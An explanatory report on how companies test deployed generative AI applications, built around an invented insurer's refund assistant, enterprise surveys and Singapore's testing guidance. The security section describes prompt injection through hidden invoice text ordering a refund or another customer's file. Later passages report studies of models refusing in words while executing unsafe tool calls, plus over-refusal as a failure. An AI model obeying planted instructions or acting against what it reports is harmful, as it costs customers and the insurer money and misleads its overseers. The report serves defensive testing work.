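# How enterprises test deployed generative AI for unexpected outcomes, security, fairness and privacy

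## Deployed generative AI systems and the four risks

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or computer code in response to a request. Most companies encounter it as a large language model (LLM), a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, which lets it answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. A company that builds a product on such a model needs to know how the product will behave before customers or staff rely on it. Companies report testing mainly for four risks: unexpected outcomes, security weaknesses, unfair treatment of people, and loss of privacy. The list comes from O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2023), a survey of the technology publisher's users, which also included "safety".

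### What a company deploys

Few companies that use generative AI own the model. European insurers told their supervisory authority, EIOPA (2026), that they rely heavily on outside providers, either buying finished products or building on models that others have trained. Usually, the company's servers send text to a supplier's model, which sends text back, and the company adds the rest of the system. Here, *application* means the whole deployed system, including the model.

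The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the common parts of such applications. An input filter screens what the user types. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, on what role to play and what to avoid. An external knowledge base supplies company documents or records. Fetching these and giving them to the model to answer from is called *retrieval*. An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Many applications also have tools, which are functions the model can call to look up an account, send an email or move money. An application in which the model uses tools to take actions over several steps is called an *agent*.

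*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined system prompts from four community collections, including leaked prompts, and found mostly operational text about how to call tools, how to format answers, and what the product can do. Safety and refusal rules took up a smaller share. The study recommends treating system prompts like any other configuration, by tracking versions and rerunning old tests after each edit (*regression testing*).

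*Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides an LLM application into three layers. The outer shell is conventional code, such as interfaces, tool connections and retries. The middle layer, orchestration, assembles the text the model receives, and the model is the innermost layer. The layers become less predictable from the outside in. Many faults also cross layers. For example, a formatting error in the shell can garble the prompt, and people then blame the model for the strange answer that results.

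### One request, step by step

The examples that follow use an invented insurer. Its AI customer assistant handles 20,000 conversations a day, reads policy documents and customer files, and can issue small refunds, including goodwill payments after a complaint. Real insurers are adopting such assistants somewhat cautiously. Customer-facing uses made up 36% of those reported to EIOPA, and most were still trials.

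Suppose a customer writes that the insurer took her €42 premium twice in March, and that she wants one payment back.

1. **Arrival.** She has logged in, and the input filter screens her message. The filter can block an honest complaint because of an angry word, or let through a message that carries an attack.
2. **Assembly.** Ordinary code joins the system prompt, the conversation so far and her customer number. A wrong number at this point sends every later step to the wrong file. An instruction left over from last year's refund rules does quieter damage.
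3. **Retrieval.** The application searches the policy documents and her file and passes the best matches to the model. The search can return an outdated clause, a namesake's record, or an uploaded document whose text someone wrote in order to steer the model.
4. **Decision.** The model produces a structured request to the refund tool, giving an amount and an account. It can misread the payment history or ask for a refund that nobody is owed.
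5. **Action.** Conventional code checks the request against a limit of, say, €100 and moves the money. If the payment system is slow to respond and the code tries again, she may be paid twice.
6. **Reply.** The model writes an answer and the output filter checks it. The answer can announce a refund that never went through, or quote a clause that does not exist.

The customer sees only the agent's reply. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, call the full record of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and observations its *trajectory*, and argue that many failures are visible only there. For example, an agent might calculate a correct €42 refund from the payment history of another customer with the same name, who happened to pay the same premium. The same mistake would produce a wrong refund if the two premiums differed. At 20,000 conversations a day, a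 fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations will appear about twice daily.

### The four risks and their borders

An *unexpected outcome* is an output or action that the organisation did not intend and would not accept. It can happen without an attacker. If the assistant mistakes both March entries for errors and refunds €84, that is an unexpected outcome, even though the refund is within the limit and the customer may never complain. The category also includes *hallucination*, a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the sources the application was given.

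It also covers undesirable content, which IMDA defines to include toxic and illegal material and anything that breaches the company's own policies, so the standard depends partly on the company. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Singapore's government technology agency, gives the example of a refund chatbot that receives a message about self-harm. A kind and harmless reply might pass any general safety check, but it would still fail the company's standard if the company wanted the chatbot to decline the subject for liability reasons. The paper also contrasts a maker of aerospace parts, for which an invented technical figure is dangerous and hateful language is an unlikely problem, with a companion chatbot, for which the priorities are reversed.

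The meaning of "safety and reliability" varies. IMDA uses the phrase for everything it tests, including attacks and data leaks. This report places it under unexpected outcomes, which gives security, fairness and privacy narrower meanings.

*Security* concerns people who set out to make the application misbehave. Suppose a customer uploads a repair invoice with a hidden instruction, in white text on a white background, to issue a €100 refund at once. If the assistant complies, this is *prompt injection*, in which a model wrongly obeys text from a user or a document as an instruction. The loss looks much like the mistaken €84, but that was an honest misreading, whereas an adversary can try again with wording adapted to the insurer's defences.

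*Fairness* concerns differences in treatment between groups of people. Suppose the assistant offers goodwill payments of €20 to €40, and customers with Turkish names receive €24 on average while others with the same complaints receive €31. Each payment is within the rules, so a reviewer would find the failure only by comparing many conversations.

The *privacy* risk is that personal or confidential information reaches someone who should not have it. For example, the assistant might retrieve the file of another customer with the same surname and read out her address and medical claim. IMDA notes that what counts as sensitive depends on the setting. An internal tool for claims handlers may properly display information that a public chatbot must not.

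Some events involve two of the four risks. If the hidden line in the invoice asks for another customer's file instead of a refund, the result is both a successful attack and a leak. This section classes it as security, because the insurer has to stop the planted instruction whatever it asks for. Privacy covers disclosures that happen without hijacking, such as when the assistant retrieves the wrong file, answers a direct question about a neighbour's policy, or reproduces records from its model's training data. Fairness and unexpected outcomes overlap too. If the assistant misreads complaints written in Portuguese and pays too little, each underpayment is an unexpected outcome, and the pattern across Portuguese speakers is a fairness problem. The insurer notices the underpayments by reviewing individual cases and the pattern by comparing averages.

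### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

To test conventional software, a programmer runs it on a chosen input and compares the output with the one the specification requires. This method assumes that the same input always gives the same output and that someone can say in advance what the right output is. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) names four properties of language models that undermine this method: open-ended outputs, several valid responses to one input, high sensitivity to context, and variation from run to run.

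*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, and at zero the output should vary very little. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at temperature zero and still got distinct outputs in about 24% of runs from GPT-4o mini and 9% from Llama 3.1 8B. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer. Both are small, older models, and the answers at zero shared most of their words, so much of the variation was in phrasing. But a small difference in wording can still matter, for example if it changes a refund amount. When a test passes one day and fails the next with nothing changed, the developer is left unsure whether she has found a defect or the result was due to chance.

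Testers also have to decide what to compare the output with. The assistant can confirm a €42 refund in hundreds of acceptable ways, and a check for one exact sentence would fail nearly all of them. A looser check, that the reply contains "€42", would wrongly pass "We cannot refund the €42". Huo and colleagues note that any check has to allow legitimate variation and still catch real failures, and that what is acceptable may also depend on who is asking.

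Inputs are also hard to enumerate. A tester can work through the combinations that matter on a refund form with a handful of fields, but a chat box accepts anything in any language, and the meaning of "yes, that one" depends on earlier messages. Testers of conventional software can measure how much of a program their tests have covered, for example by the share of its statements that ran. Huo and colleagues find no widely accepted equivalent for agents, so teams decide project by project when they have tested enough.

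A conventional program also stays the same until its owner changes it. The insurer's model belongs to a supplier. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models and found that the supplier can change the model, its filters or the routing of requests without changing the model's name. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models across ten documented releases in nineteen months. Five of the nine suppliers document a way to request a fixed version, which helps until the supplier retires that version and the customer has to move to another.

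A newer model is not always safer for a given use. In the tests of *RAIL Guard* (2026), 9.4% of GPT-5.3's answers were marked unsafe, compared with 17.0% for GPT-5.2, but 16.8% of its tool executions were unsafe, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.2. An insurer that checked only the wording of replies would have seen an improvement and missed the increase in unsafe actions.

Ma and colleagues point out that an LLM application still consists largely of conventional code, and that unit, interface and load tests work on this shell as they always have. For example, a programmer can quickly establish whether the €100 limit holds if it is a rule in the payment code, but if it is a sentence in the system prompt, the insurer can only estimate how often the model follows it.

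### Why the supplier's safety tests do not settle the matter

Suppliers test their models, and seven of the nine that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish safety figures, some at great length. Companies that deploy these models would have less testing to do if they could rely on those results.

One obstacle is that no supplier has tested whether the assistant applies this insurer's cancellation clause correctly. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of IMDA, arranged for outside specialists to test 17 real applications. Its paper *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* calls work on model safety "necessary, but not sufficient", because an application has to meet the standards of its particular use and adds points of failure beyond the model.

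The added parts also change how the model behaves. Goh and colleagues cite research in which retrieval made models less safe, and other research in which small changes to the system prompt did. The effect of tools is the best documented. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matching versions of the same harmful requests, first in plain chat and then with tools available, and used 20 fixed rules to identify forbidden actions. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the figure from 37% to 11% for Llama 3.1 70B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3 14B.

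*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found the same split in larger commercial models. All six frontier models it tested sometimes declined a request in words while making tool calls to carry out the forbidden action. Changing the wording of the system prompt moved the share of safe runs by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. These figures need careful interpretation because the requests were mostly deliberate attempts at misuse, harsher than an insurer's daily traffic, and the scoring included actions that a permission check would have stopped. In *RAIL Guard*, a safeguard that checked only text left Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 2.4% unsafe tool executions, its best result, but did little for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. A refusal in chat is therefore decent evidence about actions for some models but poor evidence for others, and the insurer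 cannot tell which applies to its model without testing the actions.

Even a perfectly relevant supplier test may not have been run on the system a customer is now using. Abraham and Bucknall found no supplier that lets outsiders confirm that the system answering requests is the one in the published evaluation. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* found the same for 13 model developers and hosting companies.

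Goh and colleagues note that a model's poor score need not rule out deployment, because measures outside the model, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely. The supplier's results are still of some use for comparison. IMDA suggests that an application should be at least as safe as its underlying model, and a company can check this by running the same tests on both.

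## What organisations say they test for

A company deploying an application has to run its own tests if the supplier's tests do not establish how the application will behave. Most evidence on how many companies do this comes from surveys in which one person per company ticks the risks that apply. The answers depend heavily on who that person is and how the question is worded.

### The O'Reilly survey of 2023

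From 14 to 27 September 2023, O'Reilly asked people whose companies were working with generative AI which risks they were testing for. The most common answer was unexpected outcomes (49%), followed by security vulnerabilities (48%). Three answers drew 46% each: safety and reliability; fairness, bias and ethics; and privacy. Fewer people chose interpretability, the ability to explain why a model gave a particular answer (35%), or model degradation, a decline in performance over time (31%).

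O'Reilly was surprised that not everyone tested for unexpected outcomes, since generative AI so often gives wrong answers. It also wanted more testing for fairness, but noted that fairness hardly matters in some applications, such as detecting crop disease from photographs. Nearly all organisations should therefore test for unexpected outcomes, but the share that should test for fairness depends on how many of the applications affect people, which O'Reilly did not ask.

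O'Reilly publicised the survey on its learning platform, received 4,782 responses and kept the 2,857 that were complete. Of those, 45% came from the software and computer hardware industries, and about three quarters came from North America or Europe. Two thirds worked for companies that used generative AI, so at most about 1,900 people could have answered the question about risks. In a random sample of that size, each percentage would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, and the order of the top five answers would mean very little. But this sample was not random, and people who study on a technical publisher's platform probably think about testing more than most.

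Only 18% had an application in live use. Another 34% were working on a first proof of concept, and most of the rest were at other stages of development. Even if everyone with a live application ticked "unexpected outcomes", the other 31 of the 49 percentage points, or nearly two thirds of the positive answers, came from people whose companies had no live application. Some had no plans for one, since 36% were using ready-made products such as ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot and not building an application. For them, "testing" may have meant little more than trying the product out.

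O'Reilly published a percentage for each risk but not for combinations of them, so the share of respondents testing for all four risks covered here could be anywhere from 0% to 46%.

### The same question before generative AI

O'Reilly asked its newsletter readers a similar question before ChatGPT existed. *AI Adoption in the Enterprise 2022* (Loukides, 2022) reports that, among respondents whose organisations had AI in production, 68% checked for unexpected outcomes, 61% for interpretability, 61% for degradation, 54% for privacy, 51% for fairness, 46% for safety and 42% for security. The report's remark that ten people made up 2% of the respondents not using AI implies that between about 340 and 560 respondents had AI in production.

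The 68% and 49% figures describe different groups, so the fall does not necessarily mean that testing declined. In 2022 O'Reilly counted only people with AI in production, and in 2023 it counted everyone working with generative AI, including those with nothing yet to release. Respondents in 2022 were also mostly describing older kinds of AI, and Loukides conceded that the survey had paid too little attention to applications of large language models.

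The change in ranking is harder to explain by the change in who was surveyed. Security rose from last place to second and was the only risk whose percentage went up. Generative AI brought new kinds of attack, including prompt injection, which O'Reilly wrote in 2023 still had no known solution. Interpretability and degradation fell furthest. That fits a shift from training one's own model to using someone else's, because O'Reilly noted that a company building on an existing model may be unable to do anything about its degradation. The company can still test for degradation, and the 31% that do looks low given that suppliers sometimes change a model without changing its name.

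One pair of surveys in the series does allow a fair comparison. *AI Adoption in the Enterprise 2021* (Loukides, 2021) drew 3,574 complete responses from the same newsletters a year earlier. From that survey to the next, the figure for unexpected outcomes fell from 71% to 68%, security stayed at 42%, and the order of the risks did not change. Only 10% of respondents who gave an email address had answered both surveys, so different people from the same audience evidently gave much the same answers. The large shifts of 2023 are therefore probably due more to the new technology and the wider group of respondents than to chance.

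### The nearest recent counterpart

The closest recent match is a June 2026 survey of 101 quality and technology leaders at US enterprises, published in HFS Research's *Reliable AI at scale requires trust engineering, not legacy QE* ("QE" is quality engineering, the department that tests software). HFS ran the survey with QualiZeal, which sells software testing. Of the enterprises, 57% had generative AI in production and 36% had agents.

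HFS asked these organisations what they measure to judge the quality of AI systems in production. The most common answer was model accuracy (88%). Next came compliance with privacy rules, at 55%, and how reliably the system handles varied inputs, at 52%. Fairness and bias drew 47%, and 46% measured safety together with adversarial robustness, which is how well a system withstands deliberate attack. Fewer measured whether the system's answers can be explained (37%) or collected evidence that they were following regulations (35%).

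For a random sample of 101 respondents, the 95% margin of error on the 47% figure for fairness is just under 10 percentage points, so the true figure could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. The gap between fairness at 47% and safety at 46% is a single respondent. Accuracy's lead over everything else is much too large to be due to chance.

Accuracy is also the least clear item on the list. Since 88% measure it and only 57% have generative AI in production, at least 31% of the sample must have been thinking of another AI system, or one still in trials. Respondents also reported measuring an F1 score (41%), which combines the share of a system's positive findings that are right with the share of real cases it finds. It suits a program that sorts claims into "fraud" and "not fraud". Someone would first have to decide what counts as accurate in the free-text replies of the insurer's assistant.

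HFS also asked which testing methods were in use:

- 73% had developers or testers review a sample of outputs by hand.
- 61% had adapted their existing automated tests, which were not built for AI.
- 59% relied on tools that monitor infrastructure, which can show that a server is slow but not that an answer is wrong.
- 53% tracked performance metrics kept by the data science team.
- 49% waited for user feedback and incident reports to reveal problems.
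- 26% did some *red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make the application fail.
- 24% had a dedicated platform for validating AI.
- 14% used an external audit or assessment.

Only 3% did not validate AI behaviour in production at all. The 26% figure for red teaming may understate how many companies attack their own systems. The option described red teaming as ad hoc and not systematic, so a company with a permanent red team might not have ticked it. The most common check on the list was a person reading a sample. If the insurer's staff read 200 of each day's 20,000 conversations, or 1%, a fault that affects two conversations a day would appear in their sample about once every 50 days, and the reader would still have to recognise it.

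QualiZeal, a vendor, has an interest in finding a shortage of testing. The company also complains of unclear ownership and thin budgets in its report, and advises companies to close the gap "or outsource it". Some of its conclusions go beyond what it asked. It states that about half of the companies "cannot demonstrate" that their models treat groups equally, but the question was what they measure in production. A company that had compared groups thoroughly before launch could truthfully have left the fairness box empty. None of this makes the counts wrong, and nearly half of respondents reported measuring fairness, which is not an especially bleak result for a vendor to publish.

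### Larger surveys with other questions

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), includes a larger survey that the institute conducted with the consultancy McKinsey. About 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). The survey did not cover China. Respondents were responsible for, or had expertise in, AI governance, risk or investment. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest too, though a less direct one than a testing company's.

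This survey asked organisations which risks they considered relevant and, separately, which they were actively mitigating. This partly answers the question O'Reilly left open about fairness. Only 30% considered equity and fairness relevant, and 22% were mitigating it. For inaccuracy the figures were 74% and 71%, for cybersecurity 72% and 61%, and for personal privacy 54% and 44%. Assuming that every organisation mitigating a risk also considered it relevant, about 96% of those that considered inaccuracy relevant were mitigating it, compared with 73% for fairness.

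In McKinsey's survey, 44% of respondents considered autonomous or unintended system actions relevant, and 29% were mitigating them. This 15-point gap is wider than the gaps for intellectual property (11 points) and privacy (10 points), which McKinsey names as the areas where mitigation lags most.

Mitigating a risk is different from testing for it. The insurer could mitigate inaccuracy without testing, by adding a warning to every reply or having staff approve each refund. It could also test for unfair payments, find them, and do nothing. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a bigger survey with 1,719 participants in 97 countries, has the same limitation because it also asks which risks organisations are working to mitigate. Companies that credited AI with substantial profits reported mitigating more risks. This may be because careful companies earn more from AI, or because heavy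 users have more risks to deal with.

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them. 40% reviewed tools periodically, and 24% assessed them once. The process could be a serious attempt to break the tool or a questionnaire sent to its supplier. "AI tools" covers both products that staff use internally and applications a company builds for its customers.

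The UK government's survey has the best sample of ordinary businesses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption Research* (2026) surveyed 3,500 firms with at least five employees by telephone between February and May 2025 and weighted the answers to match the business population by size and sector. Of the 700 firms that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking of its outputs, 17% reported some, and 2% reported none.

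The department also commissioned 100 longer interviews, which show more clearly what firms meant by "checking". Usually, the person who had used the AI was responsible for looking over the result. A small firm in the south-west of England, for instance, relied on the person generating a blog post to know the subject well enough to proofread it. Only a few firms had a set procedure, typically a checklist. Some saw no need for oversight, including a large company that used ChatGPT mainly to save time. Proofreading is a sensible check on a single blog post, but it doesn't show how an application will behave in thousands of conversations that nobody reads first.

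The NAIC (2025), the association of US state insurance regulators, surveyed 93 health insurers and found that 92% were using, planning to use or exploring AI or machine learning. A similar share had principles for governing it, and the NAIC's summary mentions testing for bias and drift (degradation). But the uses listed include fraud detection and advance approval of treatment, where conventional prediction models are common, so the survey is weak evidence about chatbots.

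The table shows what each survey asked and the answers closest to the four risks. It omits "Safety and reliability" from the O'Reilly surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | What they were asked | Unexpected outcomes | Security | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loukides, December 2021 to January 2022 | Newsletter readers with AI in production | Which risks they "checked for" | 68% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
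| O'Reilly, September 2023 | Platform users whose companies work with generative AI | Which risks they are "testing for" | 49% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, February to May 2025 | 700 UK firms using AI | How much human input or checking AI outputs receive | 84% (at least some) | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| Stanford HAI, December 2025 to January 2026 | People who oversee AI at about 500 organisations | Which risks they "actively mitigate" | 71% (inaccuracy), 29% (unintended actions) | 61% | 22% | 44% |
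| World Economic Forum, 2026 edition | Business and security leaders | Whether they have "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools" before deployment | not asked | 64% | not asked | not asked |
| HFS Research, June 2026 | 101 US quality and technology leaders | What they "currently measure to evaluate AI system quality in production" | 88% (accuracy), 52% (reliability) | 46% (with safety) | 47% | 55% |

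### Comparing the answers

Companies that tick the same box in any of these surveys may have done very different amounts of work. A manager at the insurer could truthfully say that it tests for fairness if a developer had once asked for a goodwill payment under two different names and got the same offer, or if the company ran thousands of such pairs every time it changed the system prompt. Neither O'Reilly nor HFS asked how many cases a company had tried, what result would have counted as a failure, or whether a failure would have delayed the launch.

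The surveys also cover different sets of companies, which can greatly change the results, even on the simpler question of who uses AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of US businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, found that 69% of firms actively used it. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites another survey, of US business leaders, which estimated that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI.

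Much of the disagreement comes from what each survey counts. A firm with 10,000 employees is one among millions in a count of businesses, but it weighs as much as a thousand ten-person firms in a count of workers. The Federal Reserve considers differences in sampling and in the unit counted the most likely main cause. Testing figures have the same problem. Applications checked for bias may handle most conversations with AI if the 47% who measure fairness in the HFS survey include the companies with the most customers, but less than half if they are the smaller companies.

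The other causes that the Federal Reserve suggests are how questions are framed, how much use is enough to count, what different respondents know, and the wish to give a respectable answer. All of them apply to testing, and the last probably applies more strongly, because a quality leader who says that her company does not measure privacy is admitting to a failure in her own department. A developer may know which tests ran last week but nothing about the legal department's review, while a governance chief may know the policy but not whether anyone follows it. The UK interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledges that this approach misses AI that employees use without approval, which is presumably the least tested.

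Official statistics would solve some of these problems, but the large government surveys concentrate on adoption. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 18% of businesses with ten or more employees used large language models. It has recently added questions on how extensively businesses use AI and how many of their staff use it. Asking the same sample about testing would give a far better estimate of how common it is than any of the surveys in the table.

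Measuring a trend requires asking similar groups the same question more than once. The 51%, 46% and 47% in the fairness column, from the O'Reilly and HFS surveys, therefore don't establish that fairness testing has stood still for almost five years. They come from newsletter readers with AI in production, platform users mostly without it, and 101 American executives, so their similarity could easily be a coincidence. The World Economic Forum has repeated its question about security, and the share of organisations with an assessment process rose from 37% in its 2025 edition to 64% in 2026. Stanford HAI has repeated its question about fairness, and the share actively mitigating the risk fell from 29% to 22% in a year. The later questionnaire added two new risks, which some respondents may have chosen instead, but the share mitigating inaccuracy rose by 16 points over the same period.

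## How a generative AI application is tested

To test an application, a team lists the harms that matter for its use, decides how to observe each one, gathers inputs, runs the application on them and scores the outputs. It then compares the score with a pass mark, fixes what failed and runs the test again. IMDA's Starter Kit is the fullest official guide to this procedure. IMDA released version 1.0 in January 2026 and plans to refine and expand it in stages. The guide divides unexpected outcomes into hallucination and undesirable content. It calls the fairness risk bias in decision making, the privacy risk data leakage, and the security risk vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

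Much of the advice draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, in which the AI Verify Foundation paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Sixteen of the applications were live, though seven of those were trial versions or open only to selected users. Five served customers or the public. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of how people test real systems and what they find hard, but not of how many systems pass.

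### Choosing the harms

IMDA advises companies to start from what people will use the application for, ask which of the five risks could arise in each use, and decide which would do serious damage. Severity depends partly on whether the application affects people's health or livelihood and whether it connects to other systems. Mistakes are more likely when the application acts without human approval, produces more output than anyone can review, or accepts free text.

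Customers often use the insurer's assistant to complain about a double charge. The harm to test for is the assistant paying a refund that the insurer does not owe or refusing one that it does. The €100 limit keeps each mistake small, but mistakes could be frequent because the assistant pays refunds without human approval, accepts any text customers type, and handles too many conversations for staff to review them all.

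According to the AI Verify Foundation, organisations in the pilot prioritised and tested inaccuracy in 15 applications, unsafe content in nine, unfair bias in five, and security and improper disclosure of data in three each. In O'Reilly's survey, by contrast, nearly equal shares of respondents said they tested for unexpected outcomes, security, fairness and privacy. Survey respondents can select every risk, but a company with only a few weeks of a testing firm's time has to choose. In addition, most applications in the pilot served staff and had a person checking the output, which probably made attacks and leaks seem less pressing.

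### Turning a harm into something observable

"Handles refunds badly" is too vague for a tester to count, so the insurer has to decide what in the record of a conversation would reveal the harm. This is fairly easy for a claimed double charge, because the payment records show what the insurer owes and the assistant's request to the refund tool gives an amount and an account. If the two disagree, the decision was wrong. The insurer has to check the reply separately, since the assistant could refund €42 correctly and then tell the customer that it had refused the refund.

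Qualities of free text are harder to define. Many testing toolkits include a ready-made "faithfulness" score for how well an answer agrees with the documents the application retrieved. The AI Verify Foundation warns that such a score may measure whether the documents support the answer, or only whether they contradict it. If the assistant promises a refund within three days and the policy documents don't mention timing, the answer fails when the test requires support but passes when it only checks for contradictions.

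Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), and 13 had trouble deciding what to measure or what counted as good. One called a meeting to agree on her team's terms and found that the designers and product managers were talking about the experience of using the product, while the engineers meant something quite different. The team settled on "groundedness", whether answers are based on the customer's documents, largely because it was the idea the product managers understood best and people objected to least. A team that compromises in this way can end up not measuring the harm everyone was worried about.

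### Collecting the inputs

As a rule of thumb, IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the stakes are higher. The inputs should resemble real use, so a chatbot that takes free text should be tested with conversations, not multiple-choice questions. Public test sets save work on general risks such as toxic language. IMDA recommends no public test sets for bias or data leakage, because what is fair or sensitive depends too much on the application.

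Companies rarely have suitable test inputs ready. Finding or generating them was difficult in 13 of the pilot's 17 cases, making this the most common problem the AI Verify Foundation recorded. Old records usually lack an agreed correct answer and may need personal details removed, and a new application has no records at all. Testers therefore created much of their test data. For a multinational insurer's public chatbot on road safety, the testing firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot draws its answers from. This is quick, but every question generated this way can be answered from the document, so the chatbot also needs to be tested with questions the document does not cover.

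Changi Airport in Singapore tested AskMax, its chatbot for travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport, with two kinds of generated input. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025), the testing firm Guardrails AI simulated about 100 conversations with ordinary customers for each topic in the airport's knowledge base, including some with rare or oddly phrased requests. Another firm, PRISM Eval, submitted about 27,000 hostile prompts in six categories, such as hate, illegal activity and disinformation. Its program used each reply to revise the next prompt.

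The hostile prompts tested how hard it was to make AskMax produce something harmful, but not whether it got facts right. The simulated conversations tested for invented facts, toxic language and *over-refusal*, declining a question that the knowledge base could answer. A chatbot that refused everything would score well on the hostile prompts but be no use to travellers. Guardrails AI and the airport changed their priorities partway through because the simulated conversations had revealed recurring problems they had not planned for.

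For the refund test, the insurer invents 150 customer accounts. In 60 of them, it has taken the same premium twice. In another 60, a late payment for February falls in the same month as the payment for March, so the customer sees two charges that month but is owed nothing. The remaining 30 have incomplete records, and the assistant should pass the complaint to a member of staff. Each account comes with a complaint. Some are polite, some are furious, and some are full of spelling mistakes. Claims staff write down the correct decision for each account before the test.

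### Running the whole application or one part

IMDA distinguishes output testing, which checks only what the application produces, from component testing, which examines its parts. A tester can test a component by itself, or switch it off and see how the application's results change. Component tests help to locate a fault. They are also worth running when the outputs look fine, since the €42 refund was correct even though it was calculated from the payments of another person with the same name.

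A test at Changi General Hospital shows what output testing can miss. The hospital uses a language model to summarise reports of colonoscopies (bowel examinations). Each summary gives eight facts, such as the number and size of any polyps (growths), and recommends when the patient should return, based on a US guideline. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the hospital had been grading summaries with a general open-source score. The testing firm SoftServe added separate checks of the facts and the recommendation, using ordinary scripts to compare the model's output with experts' labels for about 100 anonymised reports.

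Some recommendations were right even though the facts were wrong. Several criteria can lead to the same interval, so a mistake about the size of one polyp makes no difference if the number of polyps already calls for an early return. Testing only the recommendations would have missed these mistakes, even though the same mistakes could change the advice for another patient. SoftServe also found that extracting the facts one at a time seemed much more accurate than asking for all eight at once, which gave the hospital something specific to change.

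The test had faults. SoftServe's scripts did not cover some rare situations in the guideline, so a mismatch could come from an error in the script. The hospital had to alter its prompt slightly to get the facts in a fixed format, so the version tested was not quite the original. The team also thought that 100 reports could not capture the variety of real ones, and suggested that predicting real-world accuracy would need more, for example 1,000. Still, the work took only about 30 hours.

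Component testing requires access to what happens inside the application. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers in four of the pilot's cases could not see enough of the intermediate steps. The insurer should therefore have its assistant record the documents retrieved, the text sent to the model and every tool call. The insurer runs the refund test on a copy of the application connected to a dummy payment system, so that no money moves. Because answers vary between runs, it tests each of the 150 accounts three times, for a total of 450 runs.

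### Marking the outputs

The cheapest way to mark an application's outputs is with a rule written in code, which gives the same result every time but fails when an answer is paraphrased. Human experts can judge almost any output, but they are slow. An *LLM judge*, a language model that marks another model's outputs, can mark thousands of free-text answers, but IMDA notes that it may be inconsistent, prefer longer answers or share the weaknesses it is supposed to detect. IMDA recommends that experts check a sample of its marks.

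Most testers in the pilot combined several ways of marking outputs. They used LLM judges and human reviewers in 13 or 14 of the 17 cases each (the AI Verify Foundation's table and text disagree on which was more common), and rules in nine or ten. At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI used three automated markers. The one for hallucination split each reply into claims and looked for each claim in the knowledge base. The firm needed three or four rounds of adjustment before the markers' decisions matched what it had agreed with the airport, and its staff then reviewed a sample from every topic. How far anyone can trust a judge's marks after such tuning depends on its measurement error.

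A rule is enough to check the refund decision, because the code only has to compare the amount and account in the tool call with the correct ones. The insurer uses an LLM judge to check whether the reply to the customer accurately describes what happened. Two claims handlers mark 60 of the same replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the team investigates every disagreement. The judge must also give its reasons, because a bare "fail" would not help the programmer fix the problem.

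### Setting the pass mark

IMDA tells companies to set the threshold before testing, so that they don't see a score and then decide it was good enough. They may revise it afterwards if they record the evidence for the change. Some failures, such as giving instructions for a crime or dangerous advice about self-harm, warrant a *hard gate*, which is a threshold of zero. For other failures, IMDA suggests comparing the application with the people who did the job before, similar applications, the underlying model or the previous version.

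An application that is right 99% of the time may be dangerously wrong in the remaining 1%, so IMDA wants testers to read the failures even when the overall score is a pass. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, requires by default that 95% of responses to its 1,600 prompts be safe, but a single failure on a high-stakes matter requires investigation whatever the overall score. The prompts are designed to provoke bad answers, which most real users don't try to do, so an application that fails 5% of them will probably fail less often in real use.

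For some tests, it is unclear what counts as a good score. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it took to get an undesirable answer from AskMax, but the AI Verify Foundation found no accepted standard for how many steps a public chatbot should withstand. Comparing AskMax with bare models was of limited help because AskMax also has retrieval and filters, so the airport relied on its own expectations of quality.

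An enterprise that sets a pass mark also needs to decide what it will do if the application falls short. One practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues that she had asked what her company would do about a groundedness score of 0.5, and whether it would withdraw the product if the scores were bad. The best answer she got was that the company would watch the trend.

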